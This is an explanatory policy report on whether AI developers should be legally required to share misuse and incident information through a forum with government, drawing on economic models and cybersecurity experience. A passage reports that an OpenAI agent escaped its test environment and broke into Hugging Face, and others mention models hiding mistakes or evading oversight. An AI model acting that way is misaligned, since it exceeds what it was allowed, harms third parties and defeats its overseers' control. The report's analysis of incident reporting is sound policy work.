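# Compulsory information-sharing forums for AI developers and government

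## What a compulsory information-sharing forum is, and what exists now

A compulsory information-sharing forum for AI is a standing body that the law requires competing AI developers to join, where they and government agencies regularly tell one another about misuse, incidents and threats. Airlines, nuclear operators and banks have long had channels for warning their competitors, some voluntary and some compulsory, and people who want a similar body for AI often start from those examples.

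The companies in question are frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Lawmakers define them by computing power, revenue or both. The *Advanced AI Framework* proposed by Anthropic (2026), which develops the Claude models, would cover companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Few companies meet these criteria, and most of them are direct competitors.

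A forum of rival developers can spread warnings, but it can also spread competitively sensitive information, such as prices, costs, release dates and research plans, that would help the members compete less or copy one another. The questions are therefore whether compulsion brings out more useful information than voluntary exchange does, and how lawmakers should design a forum whose members are rivals.

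### Sharing, reporting and responding

*Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) usefully distinguishes three terms that people often treat as synonyms. It is a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The brief defines information sharing as a continuous exchange in several directions, which is meant for learning and prevention and depends heavily on trust. Incident reporting starts only after a defined event has happened. It goes one way, from the company to an authority, and is usually a legal obligation. Incident response means containing and repairing the damage while the incident is still going on.

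Suppose thieves copy a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that anyone with enough computers can then run. The developer's security team responds by cutting off access, calling in forensic consultants and working out what the thieves took. The company also files an incident report, a formal notice to an agency, within a legal deadline. Neither step helps a competitor whose servers have the same weakness. The competitor needs someone to tell it how the thieves got in, preferably before they try again.

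If the thieves failed, the attempt would be a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not. Many reporting rules would not cover it. The Frontier Model Forum thinks voluntary channels generally suit near misses better.

A compulsory forum combines the continuous, many-sided exchange of information sharing with the legal obligation of incident reporting, so it does not fit into just one of these categories. The brief does not discuss that combination directly, but it warns that a company will limit what it tells the others if taking part in a forum can expose it to reporting requirements. The warning comes from the developers' own association, which told a workshop at the US standards agency NIST that it takes no part in mandatory incident reporting. The association has an obvious interest in keeping information sharing separate from mandatory reporting. It could still be right,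 and other industries' records can help settle whether it is.

### Attending and disclosing

"Mandatory" is ambiguous too. A law can require a company to join and take part in a body (a duty to attend), to hand over specified information (a duty to disclose), or both.

In the familiar form of compulsory disclosure, each developer reports to government separately, without a forum. Axios' *Commerce Department starts requiring AI model operators to report key security data* (2024) describes how the US Commerce Department began in January 2024 to require certain developers to report safety test results and other details to it before they released a model. The department relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct parts of the economy for national defence. It would not name the companies covered. President Trump revoked the underlying order a year later. In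 October 2026 the White House again called incident reporting mandatory but stated no penalty, according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*.

There seems to be no AI forum that requires attendance but leaves disclosure voluntary. A law might create one by requiring every frontier developer to send a security officer to a monthly meeting and letting that officer decide what to tell the others. This would bring the right people together and let an agency brief them all at once, but it would not stop a member from taking notes and keeping quiet. Economists call this free riding, which means benefiting from what others share while sharing little oneself.

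A forum also has to pass information back out to its other members, so the two duties together do not make one. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, contains both duties. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* explained that developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme and, on request, hand over code, training data and model weights. All of that would go only to the department, so a competitor with the same problem would learn nothing from it.

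### Four arrangements, three of them in use

Most of what exists for AI, or what people have proposed, fits one of four arrangements.

| Arrangement | Duty to attend | Duty to disclose | Who receives the information | Current AI example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry club | No | No | Other members | Frontier Model Forum |
| Voluntary government clearinghouse | No | No | Agencies and participating companies | Gold Eagle |
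| Compulsory report to one agency | No | Yes | The agency | California's SB 53 |
| Compulsory standing forum | Yes | Yes, for specified information | Agencies and all members | None in the United States |

The members of the Frontier Model Forum signed their sharing agreement in March 2025. A clearinghouse is a central office that receives reports, checks them and passes them to those who can act. Gold Eagle, which the White House launched in July 2026, does this for software vulnerabilities in critical infrastructure, but it does not make reporting mandatory, according to National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight*. California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*. California's law took effect in January 2026 and does make reporting compulsory, requiring incident reports within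 15 days, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

No American jurisdiction appears to have enacted a compulsory standing forum for AI by December 2026. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reported that Congress had passed no federal AI law by mid-October. At the start of December, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) described Representative Lori Trahan as still reworking the FRONTIER Act, the main House bill on the subject.

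The pending bills mostly propose arrangements from other rows of the table. The FRONTIER Act would send incident reports to a new Under Secretary of Commerce, according to *Frontier Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026). Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act would set up a voluntary reporting system. The closest proposal to a forum is one line in Anthropic's framework, which recommends channels through which developers could report to an agency "and to other Covered Developers" any attempts to copy their models. Most of the surrounding recommendations begin with "require", but this one begins with "create channels", so it is unclear whether anyone would have to use them.

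The conclusion is firm only for the United States. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office, which is reporting to an authority rather than sharing information in a forum.

### Why one firm's information matters to the others

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a man uses one company's chatbot to write and debug software for breaking into hospital networks. After three weeks, the company's safety team notices and closes his account. That evening he opens an account with a competitor, using the same payment card and network address, and continues where he left off.

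The competitor starts with no information about him, while the first company holds the details needed to recognise him: the card, the address, the pattern of his activity and the wording of his requests. Details that let others recognise an attack or an abuser are called threat indicators. But the first company has already solved its own problem by banning him, and telling a rival would take up some of its lawyers' time and mostly benefit the rival.

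A government agency can identify the man, investigate him and warn the hospitals, which no company can do, and it may already know the network address from another case. But it can only connect the information it receives. If each company deals with him quietly, the agency sees nothing, or only one closed account that looks trivial.

A company in the first company's position might gladly pass on the card number and the network address, which show it doing its job, but say nothing about the three weeks of help its chatbot gave him, which show it failing. Competitors may most need to hear about those three weeks, because their own filters could have the same hole.

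Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. American developers say that Chinese labs have done this to their models on an industrial scale, using deceptive accounts. Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, testified that the information needed to stop it is scattered across many companies, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*. Each company sees only the accounts on its own service. Blocking a lab from one service may not be enough, because if several companies have comparable models, the lab could train on the outputs of another.

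During an evaluation, an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July 2026 without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI announced on 21 July that it was responsible (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). A standing forum might have shortened the five-day gap, depending on when OpenAI learned it was responsible and whether it would have said so in front of competitors and officials.

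### What each side expects compulsion to do

Supporters of compulsory sharing argue that companies withhold information that makes them look bad. In Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025), Ben Colman, who runs the deepfake-detection company Reality Defender, compared AI incidents with data breaches. He said that when companies hide a breach, only the attackers know about it, and customers find out once their data is on the dark web. Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society, a nonprofit that wants a national AI incident database, said in the same article that the government typically learns about AI failures from the media.

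Representative Nathaniel Moran made a similar complaint when he introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act. His bill would give developers seven days to tell the Commerce Department about dangerous activity, including thefts of model weights and attempts by models to evade human oversight, according to Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* argues that if the law punishes negligent or deliberate misreporting, developers have a strong reason to build the internal processes that honest reporting needs.

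If this view is right, making reporting compulsory should bring more reports, including some about events that reflect badly on whoever files them. Where reporting stays voluntary, embarrassing events should come out late and through victims or journalists. The view also implies that a duty without penalties changes little, so the White House's October 2026 demand would be a poor test of compulsion.

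A higher count of reports would prove little by itself, because reports can multiply without anyone becoming more candid. AI incidents in the OECD's database, for example, rose by almost half between April and October 2025. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, told Bloomberg Government that sweeping disclosure mandates sometimes backfire and produce information of little use, and that reports could expose companies to litigation. Jeanmarie replied that a company that reports incidents and fixes the causes can show a court that it acted reasonably. Thierer would accept a narrower focus on critical incidents, so the two disagree less about severe events. Reporting in other industries should be judged by whether anyone learned from the reports and acted on them.

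Defenders of voluntary exchange think companies withhold information more from fear of legal risk than from embarrassment, and that the solution is to remove the risk. The Frontier Model Forum argues that sharing quickly loses value once participants expect a regulatory penalty, a competitive disadvantage or a lawsuit. Just Security describes a researcher who finds a flaw that probably affects other developers' models and wants to call a counterpart. Competition law restricts what rivals may arrange between themselves, but how it applies to such a call is unclear. The company's lawyers cannot approve the call quickly, and a busy researcher may not even ask them.

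The proposed remedy is a safe harbor, a legal rule that protects a company from liability if it shares information under stated conditions. Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks, with two members of the House, proposed one in July 2026. According to the Office of Sen. Adam Schiff's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026), their bill would let developers share threat information about listed AI security risks. Price-fixing, market allocation and boycotts would stay illegal, and the companies would carry the burden of proof. Companies would also need internal controls to limit other uses of the information they receive. These controls are a form of use limitation, a rule that shared information may serve only stated purposes. Other forms bar an agency from using the information to punish the company that supplied it.

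On this account, legal protection alone should increase sharing, even without a duty to share. Companies should then also share near misses and early signals they only half understand, which no reporting law would catch. Including an agency with the power to punish them should reduce sharing. American cybersecurity offers a test. US competition authorities announced in 2014 that antitrust law should not block the sharing of information about cyber threats, and Congress wrote that assurance into law in 2015. An industry supporter quoted by the Office of Sen. Jim Banks (2026) calls that law a proven foundation for the AI bill. If legal fear was the main obstacle, companies should have shared a good deal more after 2015 than before.

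Legal fear may not be the main obstacle to cooperation in AI. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said in September 2026 that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks and saw no need for an antitrust waiver (NDTV Profit, *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*). The essay in Just Security calls antitrust fear a central factor, but it comes from people who drafted a forerunner of the bill, and they acknowledge that competitive pressure and personal rivalries may also limit cooperation. A safe harbor would not remove those two obstacles.

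Some critics distrust central bodies of either kind because such bodies concentrate power and move slowly. Much of their argument in 2026 concerned a plan by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for a self-regulatory organisation modelled on the one that oversees American stockbrokers. Aidan Gomez, who heads the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He agrees that AI needs guardrails, but in CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body* he objects to who writes them and who gets to take part. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that requests for an antitrust exemption sounded like "moat digging". Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, but they think safety talks can go ahead under a suitable structure.

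These critics mostly object to exemptions and standard-setting, so their argument applies less directly to a forum that passes on information about threats. Members have little to collude over if they only circulate network addresses, but much more if they also discuss release dates. The argument still extends to such a forum fairly easily, because the Schiff–Banks bill would also protect agreements to delay the development or release of a model when the purpose is to address a listed risk.

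When the Commerce Department began collecting test results in 2024, industry groups told it that government review would slow innovation. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a vague mandate can overwhelm members with low-value material, and that having a way to receive reports doesn't guarantee that anyone has the capacity to act on them.

If the sceptics are right, we should expect warnings to reach competitors later through a central body than through direct contact or open publication, membership to stay narrow, and the agenda to drift from threats towards commercial matters. The Frontier Model Forum already provides some evidence of narrow membership, since it includes no startups and SpaceXAI is not a member. A duty to attend would bring in large developers that now stay outside, but a threshold like the one Anthropic proposes would leave small developers out by law.

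Many people hold a mixture of these views. Jeanmarie wants compulsory reports for deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure and threats involving weapons of mass destruction, and voluntary ones for near misses. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insuring AI, recommends compulsory disclosure of severe incidents alongside a voluntary, anonymised database at NIST. It also recommends an information sharing and analysis center (ISAC) for AI. An ISAC is a body, usually run by an industry, that collects and passes on threat information. Both proposals assume that compulsory and voluntary reporting can run side by side. The Frontier Model Forum accepts that they can, but only if the triggers for compulsory reports are narrow. It argues that if the triggers are too broad, companies will stop volunteering early warnings.

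## What economic models predict about rivals sharing information

Economists began to model the exchange of security information between rivals in the early 2000s, when the US government was encouraging industries to set up ISACs. Their models describe computer break-ins at ordinary companies, and no model can show how much a real AI developer will disclose. But models can show which assumptions lead companies to share information or withhold it. This is useful because supporters of compulsory and voluntary sharing disagree mainly about what a company loses by sharing.

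### Why companies that would gain from sharing hold back

*Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003) models two firms, each protecting one set of data, such as customer records. A firm loses a fixed sum if someone breaks in. It can spend money to make a break-in less likely, though each extra dollar helps less than the one before. It can also share none, some or all of what it learns, and whatever it shares gives the other firm extra protection. Each firm tries to minimize the sum of its security spending and expected losses.

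If an outside body fixes the share of information each firm must pass on, and can enforce this at no cost, each firm spends the same as before or less, because part of its protection now comes free. Total costs fall for both firms. Security itself may stay the same, improve or get worse, depending on the assumptions. If received information replaces a firm's own spending, the firm cuts back until it is exactly as safe as before, and the whole gain is money saved. In one of the paper's numerical examples, a firm that would lose 100 in a break-in cuts its spending from 1.70 to 1.56 once it receives information, and its chance of a break-in rises from about 0.185% to 0.194%. The firm is still better off, because it saves more on security than it loses in extra expected damage.

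The calculation leaves out the firm's customers, who may not benefit. This matters for AI because much of the harm from a misused model falls on people other than the developer, so a forum could save developers money without making anyone else safer.

Gordon and colleagues then let each firm choose how much to share. Sharing costs nothing in this version and no information leaks, yet they conclude that the only equilibrium is no sharing at all. (An equilibrium is an outcome in which no firm can do better by changing only its own choice.) Firms hold back because when firm A shares more, firm B spends less on its own security, so B has less to pass back and A ends up worse protected. This is a fairly weak reason not to share, since a firm that receives nothing from its rival loses nothing by sharing. But any direct cost, such as a few hours of a lawyer's time, would also discourage sharing.

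One proposed remedy for free riding is for the sharing body to charge each member for the losses that the other members suffer, minus a fixed sum equal to the losses they would suffer on average if everyone behaved ideally. A member that withheld a useful warning would then pay for the damage. In theory this removes free riding completely, but the body would have to measure every member's losses and know how each member's spending affects its risk. That seems very hard to do for AI misuse, where the victims are often not members and the damage may surface months later.

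Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, reach a more hopeful result by including how customers react. In their model, two firms selling similar products first choose how much to invest in security and how much information to share, then set prices. A firm that shares risks a leak about its breaches, which would scare off buyers. But customers buy more from a firm when they know it receives its rival's security information, because they trust its defences more.

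Under these assumptions, when one firm shares or invests more, the other responds by doing more of both. Surprisingly, firms also share more when their products are closer substitutes. Firms selling close substitutes are pushed into price wars, but if A's information raises demand for B's product, B can raise its price, which lets A raise its own. A therefore gains by helping B, partly at customers' expense. Gal-Or and Ghose find that society still benefits from the better security, unless the members also use their meetings to fix prices.

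The hopeful result holds only if sharing information raises demand for the firm that receives it. If sharing lowers that demand, neither firm shares anything. The incentive to share also weakens if the information lowers the rival's cost of each additional sale, because the rival can then undercut the firm that helped it.

It isn't clear which case fits AI. A disaster at one developer might frighten customers away from all of them, which would give each a commercial reason to help the others avoid one. Or customers might move to the competitor that looks safer. Gordon and colleagues assume that this switching doesn't happen, and they acknowledge that profiting from a rival's breach would be reason enough for a firm to withhold information. Even in Gal-Or and Ghose's favourable case, firms that decide separately share less than is best for the industry, and even the industry's optimum is below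 society's. Both models therefore predict a shortfall in sharing that a mandate could correct, though the shortfall is much larger in Gordon and colleagues' model.

### A mandate in numbers

Suppose two AI developers, A and B, each hold a report about a new way of getting past safety filters. Each report is worth 6 to the other company and costs its holder 2 to share, counting staff time, legal review and embarrassment. The units could be hundreds of thousands of dollars, but only the proportions matter.

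| | B shares | B withholds |
|---|---|---|
| A shares | A gains 4, B gains 4 | A loses 2, B gains 6 |
| A withholds | A gains 6, B loses 2 | Neither gains anything |

Suppose two rival developers, A and B, each choose whether to share information. If B shares, A gains 6 by withholding and 4 by sharing. If B withholds, A gains nothing by withholding and loses 2 by sharing. Withholding is A's dominant strategy because it leaves A better off by 2 whatever B does. B faces the same payoffs, so both withhold and gain nothing, although each would have gained 4 if both had shared.

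A duty to attend changes none of these numbers, since each company would still save 2 by withholding its report.

A duty to disclose gives a company a financial reason to share only if withholding costs more than sharing. If an auditor has a chance a of finding a withheld report and the fine is F, withholding costs a × F on average. Sharing costs 2, so a company that cares only about money shares if a × F is greater than 2. With a 10% chance of discovery, the fine has to exceed 20, ten times the cost of sharing.

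Now suppose the report creates legal liability, because someone suing the company can obtain it and quote it in court. If this raises the expected cost of sharing by 3, to a total of 5, the fine has to rise in proportion.

| Chance that an auditor finds a withheld report | Fine must exceed, if sharing costs 2 | Fine must exceed, if liability raises the cost to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20 | 50 |
| 25% | 8 | 20 |
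| 50% | 4 | 10 |
| 100% | 2 | 5 |

A safe harbor that removed the liability would lower the required fine at 10% from 50 back to 20. The safe harbor alone would not get a company to report, because withholding would still save it 2. So if the companies deal with each other only once, legal protection makes a mandate easier to enforce but does not replace it.

If the liability were 5 rather than 3, sharing would cost 7, more than the report is worth to the rival. A law that enforced sharing would then leave each company 1 worse off than if both had stayed silent. The law might still be a good one, because the table counts only the two developers. The warning might also protect others, such as a hospital, and any damages a developer pays go to someone else.

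### Why audits decide whether a reporting law works

Much more complex models lead to much the same condition. In *The economics of mandatory security breach reporting to authorities*, Laube and Böhme (2016) model firms that must report breaches to an agency, which uses the reports to advise other firms. They assume that firms have little reason to report unless the agency audits them and punishes those that fail to do so.

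In a 2015 workshop version of the paper, Laube and Böhme show that firms report only if the chance of an audit is at least the cost of disclosure divided by the sum of that cost and the fine. This condition is slightly easier to satisfy than the one above because they assume that a firm caught hiding a breach bears the cost of disclosure as well as the fine. In the example, a fine of 18 would be enough at a 10% chance of discovery. The two conditions are the same when the cost comes from writing a candid report, because a company that never wrote one has nothing for a court to read and so avoids that cost even if it is caught.

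Without audits, the size of the fine makes no difference, and the number of audits needed can be very large. If the fine equals the cost of disclosure, the regulator has to audit half of all firms. Laube and Böhme calculate that this would mean more than 40,000 audits in Germany, which had about 80,000 firms with more than 50 employees in 2012.

Laube and Böhme assume that an audit finds every breach. Audits of AI developers might not, even though a regulator could visit every frontier developer each year. A developer's records may cover an enormous number of conversations, and an inspector could spend weeks on site without finding the one account that mattered. The relevant probability is the chance of finding a particular withheld incident, which could stay low even with monthly inspections.

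Auditors also cannot tell a company that hid a breach from one that never noticed it. Laube and Böhme assume in their calculations that firms miss 20% of breaches, and a firm that missed one pays the same fine as a firm that hid one. A regulator can save on audits by raising fines, but then an honest company that overlooked a breach occasionally pays a very large penalty. Punishing only companies that demonstrably knew would be fairer, but it would weaken the incentive to look for breaches. A developer that monitored its users less closely would have less to report.

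*Mandatory Security Information Sharing with Authorities* (Laube and Böhme, 2015) found that firms that must report to an authority may spend too much on detecting breaches and too little on preventing them. Some enforcement practices may shift their priorities back towards prevention.

In the main model, a reporting law lowers total costs only when weaknesses spread easily from one firm to another, disclosure is cheap, firms are good at noticing breaches, and the agency is good at turning reports into useful advice. AI may meet the first condition, at least where the same trick works on several companies' models. The last condition is more doubtful, and it bears directly on the choice between a one-way report and a forum. If the agency only files the reports, companies bear the whole cost of disclosure and their competitors learn nothing. Laube and Böhme conclude that, even under optimistic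 assumptions about the agency, it may be difficult to set penalties at a level where the law does more good than harm.

Real reports vary in quality, but the analysis so far assumes only that a company either hands one over or does not. Suppose A could satisfy the law with two vague paragraphs that cost 0.5 to write and are worth 1 to B. A saves 1.5 compared with the full report, so it will write the full report only if the expected penalty for vagueness exceeds 1.5. If an inspector can confirm only that a report exists, A will submit the vague paragraphs. This is probably the best theoretical reason to doubt that a mandate that increases the number of reports also increases how much rivals learn from them.

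### When voluntary exchange sustains itself

In the worked example, the companies meet only once. Frontier developers expect to deal with each other for years, so each has something to lose by withholding information.

Suppose two rivals, A and B, exchange new reports every month, and each stops for good once it catches the other withholding. By sharing, A gains 4 a month for as long as the arrangement lasts. By withholding, A gains 6 this month and nothing afterwards. If each round has a one-in-three chance of being followed by another, the arrangement lasts 1.5 rounds on average, so sharing is worth 4 × 1.5 = 6, the same as withholding. If the chance is higher than that, the rivals will keep sharing voluntarily, without a law requiring it.

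Sharing can last only if the chance of another round is at least the cost of sharing divided by the value of the report received, here 2 divided by 6, or one in three. If liability raises the cost to 5, each round is worth only 1 to each side, and the chance of another round has to be at least five in six. The best argument the models offer for a safe harbor without a mandate is that legal protection could sustain an exchange between companies that expect to keep meeting, although it does nothing for companies that meet once.

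The arrangement also depends on each company noticing when the other withholds a report, which it often cannot do. If B discovers only one in ten withheld reports, the required chance of another round again rises to five in six, even with no liability. With liability as well, it rises to about 98%. Even a voluntary forum could help, because members who compare notes on the same attacker are more likely to notice that one of them must have seen the attacker earlier and kept quiet.

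In Gal-Or and Ghose's model, if one firm commits to a level of sharing before its rival decides, the rival follows, and both share more and earn more than if they had chosen simultaneously. A large developer that publishes its first few reports unconditionally may therefore be acting in its own interest.

Repeated exchange doesn't sustain sharing between partners who are too unequal. Suppose a large developer's reports are worth 6 to a small one, the small one's reports are worth 1 to the large one, and the large developer loses 2 each time it shares. It loses more than it gains in every round, so it will decline however long the relationship lasts. Voluntary clubs should therefore form among companies of similar size and skill, and leave out the ones that most need the information. A mandate could bring them in, but the large developer would be helping a competitor at a loss and would have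 a strong incentive to write vaguely.

Rivals are also less likely to keep sharing information when they expect the relationship to end soon. A developer that expects to pull decisively ahead next year has little reason to care whether its rivals send it reports the year after.

### What sharing does to a race

The information in these examples helps a company protect itself. Members of a forum might also learn how far ahead of or behind their rivals they are, which can change how much risk they take.

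*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a level of capability, then chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If it doesn't, there is a disaster that is equally bad for everyone. The model also includes enmity, which measures how much a team minds losing. At 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and at 1, it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

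For two teams with an enmity of 1 and capabilities from 0 to 2, the formulas give no risk of disaster if neither team knows either capability, a 33% risk if each knows only its own, and a 42% risk if both capabilities are public.

The extra danger comes from close races. For example, a team with a capability of 1.5 that knows nothing about its rival chooses a safety level of 0.75, which leaves a 25% risk of disaster. If it learns that its rival's capability is 1.4, its lead is only 0.1, so it lowers its safety level to 0.1 and the risk rises to 90%. If it learns instead that its rival's capability is 0.3, it chooses complete safety and the risk falls to zero. With these numbers, the added risk in close races outweighs, on average, the reduced risk in lopsided ones.

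Sharing information between rivals does not always raise the risk. Suppose enmity is 0.5 and capabilities range from 0 to 0.5, so that cutting corners matters more relative to skill. The risk is then 50% when no team knows any team's capability, 78% when each team knows only its own, and 67% when every team knows everyone's. Armstrong and colleagues point out this exception, but people who cite the paper to claim that information is dangerous may miss it.

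*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) examines when the result holds and when it reverses. The racers are states, and luck plays a part. In Armstrong and colleagues' model the highest score always wins, but here it only improves the odds, by an amount the paper calls decisiveness. If decisiveness and enmity are both high, a small lead nearly settles the race, and public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge. As luck becomes more important, cutting corners improves a racer's odds less, and a racer that sees it is far behind competes less hard, so public knowledge becomes safer. In the case the paper plots, with an enmity of 0.9, the switch comes where a lead of 0.1, on a capability scale from 0 to 1.44, gives the leader roughly a 65% chance of winning. Publicity can therefore make a race more dangerous even when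 the outcome is far from certain.

Emery-Xu and colleagues use the Cold War to illustrate how information about a rival can slow a race or speed it up. In 1957 the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States built quickly in response. By 1961 the United States had 40 such missiles and the Soviet Union had 4, so better information might have slowed that race. Public information had the opposite effect when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957. The Americans were close behind, so they revived a delayed satellite programme and launched their own satellite four months later. These cases show that both effects are plausible, but they do not test the theory, because Emery-Xu and colleagues picked one case to illustrate each combination of secrecy and distance between rivals.

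It is hard to say which kind of race AI resembles. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be high when a new technology improves on an existing one and everyone can see how effort turns into results. This fits companies that make better models largely by scaling up known methods. But AI developers share a market, and coming second can still be very profitable. The models justify caution about circulating capabilities through a forum, but they don't support a confident forecast of the effects.

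Evidence about how people behave in such races is thin. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, analysed 338 participants who played a game in pairs. Players repeatedly chose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps but raised their risk of a setback. They chose the unsafe option more often after their opponent had done so, and more often when they were behind than when they were ahead. This fits the worry that telling a company it is behind could make it less careful. But these findings came from exploratory analysis after the preregistered hypotheses failed. The experiment also did not vary what players knew about each other, so it cannot show whether secrecy would have made them more careful.

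A forum might also tell its members whether a rival has stopped. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies developing a technology, where each advance of the frontier raises the risk of a disaster that ends both businesses. Either company can stop for good and keep earning from what it has already built. If each company sees immediately when the other stops, the race ends no later than the point where going further alone is no longer worth the risk. A company that stops there knows its rival will notice and will then prefer to stop as well.

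If a company is slow to learn that its rival has stopped, the rival may fall behind for months. Neither may then be willing to stop first, and in some equilibria both keep racing until the disaster happens. Faster detection usually helps. But when each company is only moderately confident that the other is rational, somewhat faster detection can tempt both to wait for the other to stop, when they would otherwise have stopped immediately. Even faster detection restores that outcome, and both stop immediately.

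### Hazard information and capability information

Together, these models suggest that a forum would need to distinguish hazard information from capability information. Hazard information covers what can go wrong and how to recognise or prevent it. Capability information covers how far a rival has got, how it got there, or what it plans to release and when. The firms in Gordon and colleagues' model exchange almost entirely hazard information, whereas capability information becomes public in the models of Armstrong and of Emery-Xu.

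Sharing safety findings affects a race differently from revealing who is ahead. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team gives up one unit of speed for each unit of safety. Suppose a developer discovers that a certain training method causes models to hide their mistakes, and finds a quick test that catches it. If both developers receive the test, each can reach the same level of safety while giving up less speed, and neither learns anything about the gap between them. Announcing the gap doesn't reduce the speed they must give up for safety, and it shows a leader with a narrow lead how little safety it can add without falling behind. Sharing technical know-how can be even worse because it helps the laggard catch up, and when everyone can see who is ahead, a close race is more dangerous than a lopsided one.

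Fudenberg and Koh's model gives hazard information a further use. Their companies stop when the proportional gain in profit from going a little further no longer exceeds the added risk of disaster, and both know exactly how large that risk is. Real developers do not. If they have been underestimating it, solid evidence from a rival's near miss should bring the stopping point forward for both of them. (Evidence that they had overestimated it would push the stopping point back.)

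However, hazard information can also make its recipient less careful. The firm in Gordon and colleagues' example received free protection and cut its own spending so much that it ended up slightly less safe than before. A developer that receives a rival's safety test could likewise respond by taking more risks elsewhere.

Sharing capability is not always harmful. In *The IAEA Solution*, a laggard agrees not to pursue one dangerous technology, and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a deal can sometimes prevent a race without anyone to enforce it. But a developer whose plans leak through routine incident reports has made no such deal and gets nothing in return.

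Some information is easy to classify. An abuser's payment card and network address are hazard information, and a release date is capability information. Incident reports are harder because many contain both. A full account of how OpenAI's agent escaped and broke into Hugging Face could have warned other developers about a weakness in their own test environments, but it would also have shown them how good OpenAI's agents had become at hacking. OpenAI could leave out the model's name, size and stage of training, and still describe the escape route and the repair. Even then, other developers could infer something about the model from a clever enough escape route.

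### What the models leave out

Reputation appears in these models at most as a fixed cost, or through customers' general confidence, but it may be the largest cost. Laube and Böhme cite research by Cavusoglu and colleagues in which firms lost an average of 2.1% of their market value within two days of announcing a security breach. For a company worth $100 billion, that is $2.1 billion, and a fixed fine in an AI law could be trivial by comparison. The figure applies to public announcements, so confidential reports should cost much less if they stay confidential. Reputation can also encourage sharing. Companies may call a competitor they know to be candid when they would not call others, and they may leave a member they all suspect of holding back out of useful conversations.

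The models also leave out informal conversations between people at rival firms. Gordon and colleagues mention sharing through personal relationships in a footnote, but set it aside as useful but unpredictable and short-lived. It may deserve more weight for AI. A safety researcher who phones a former colleague at a rival company spends ten minutes on the call rather than a week on legal review, and the two may expect to trade favours for the rest of their careers, whoever employs them. In terms of the worked example, the cost of sharing is close to zero and the chance of another round is close to one. However, competition law restricts some of what they may discuss, and friends can reveal a release date as easily as a safety warning. Informal sharing also reaches only people with the right contacts. A formal forum could extend these exchanges to everyone else, or it could end them if lawyers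 required all contact to go through the official channel. None of these models can show which is more likely.

The regulator in Laube and Böhme's model wants only to keep society's total costs low. Its advice can vary in effectiveness, but it never leaks a report, uses one to embarrass a company it dislikes, or passes a newly discovered weakness to a part of government that would rather exploit it than fix it. Companies worry about such behaviour. Gal-Or and Ghose report that in 2003 the security firm Next Generation Software Services broke off relations with CERT, a reporting centre sponsored by the US government, after accusing it of passing details of software flaws to potential competitors. They also mention firms' fear that outsiders could obtain shared information through freedom-of-information requests.

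A company that expects its reports to be misused will add the expected harm to the cost of sharing, as it does with liability. If that harm is 3, the fine needed at a 10% chance of discovery again rises from 20 to 50. The government can raise the fine by passing a law, but this cannot remove the company's suspicion. A higher fine might even increase suspicion, because it would give the agency that collects the reports more power over the companies that write them.

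## Measured results of voluntary exchange in cybersecurity

Economic models predict that rivals will share too little information, but not by how much. Researchers and government auditors have measured voluntary sharing in cybersecurity, where it has a long history. Their results show what companies share when they have a choice and how useful it is to recipients. None of the programmes studied compelled companies to share, so the results don't show what a mandate would achieve.

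### Take-down companies that kept their lists to themselves

Phishing sites imitate banks or other trusted businesses to steal passwords. Banks hire specialist take-down companies to get the sites removed. *The Consequence of Non-Cooperation in the Fight Against Phishing* (Moore and Clayton, 2008) examined six months of lists of phishing addresses from several sources, including two take-down companies.

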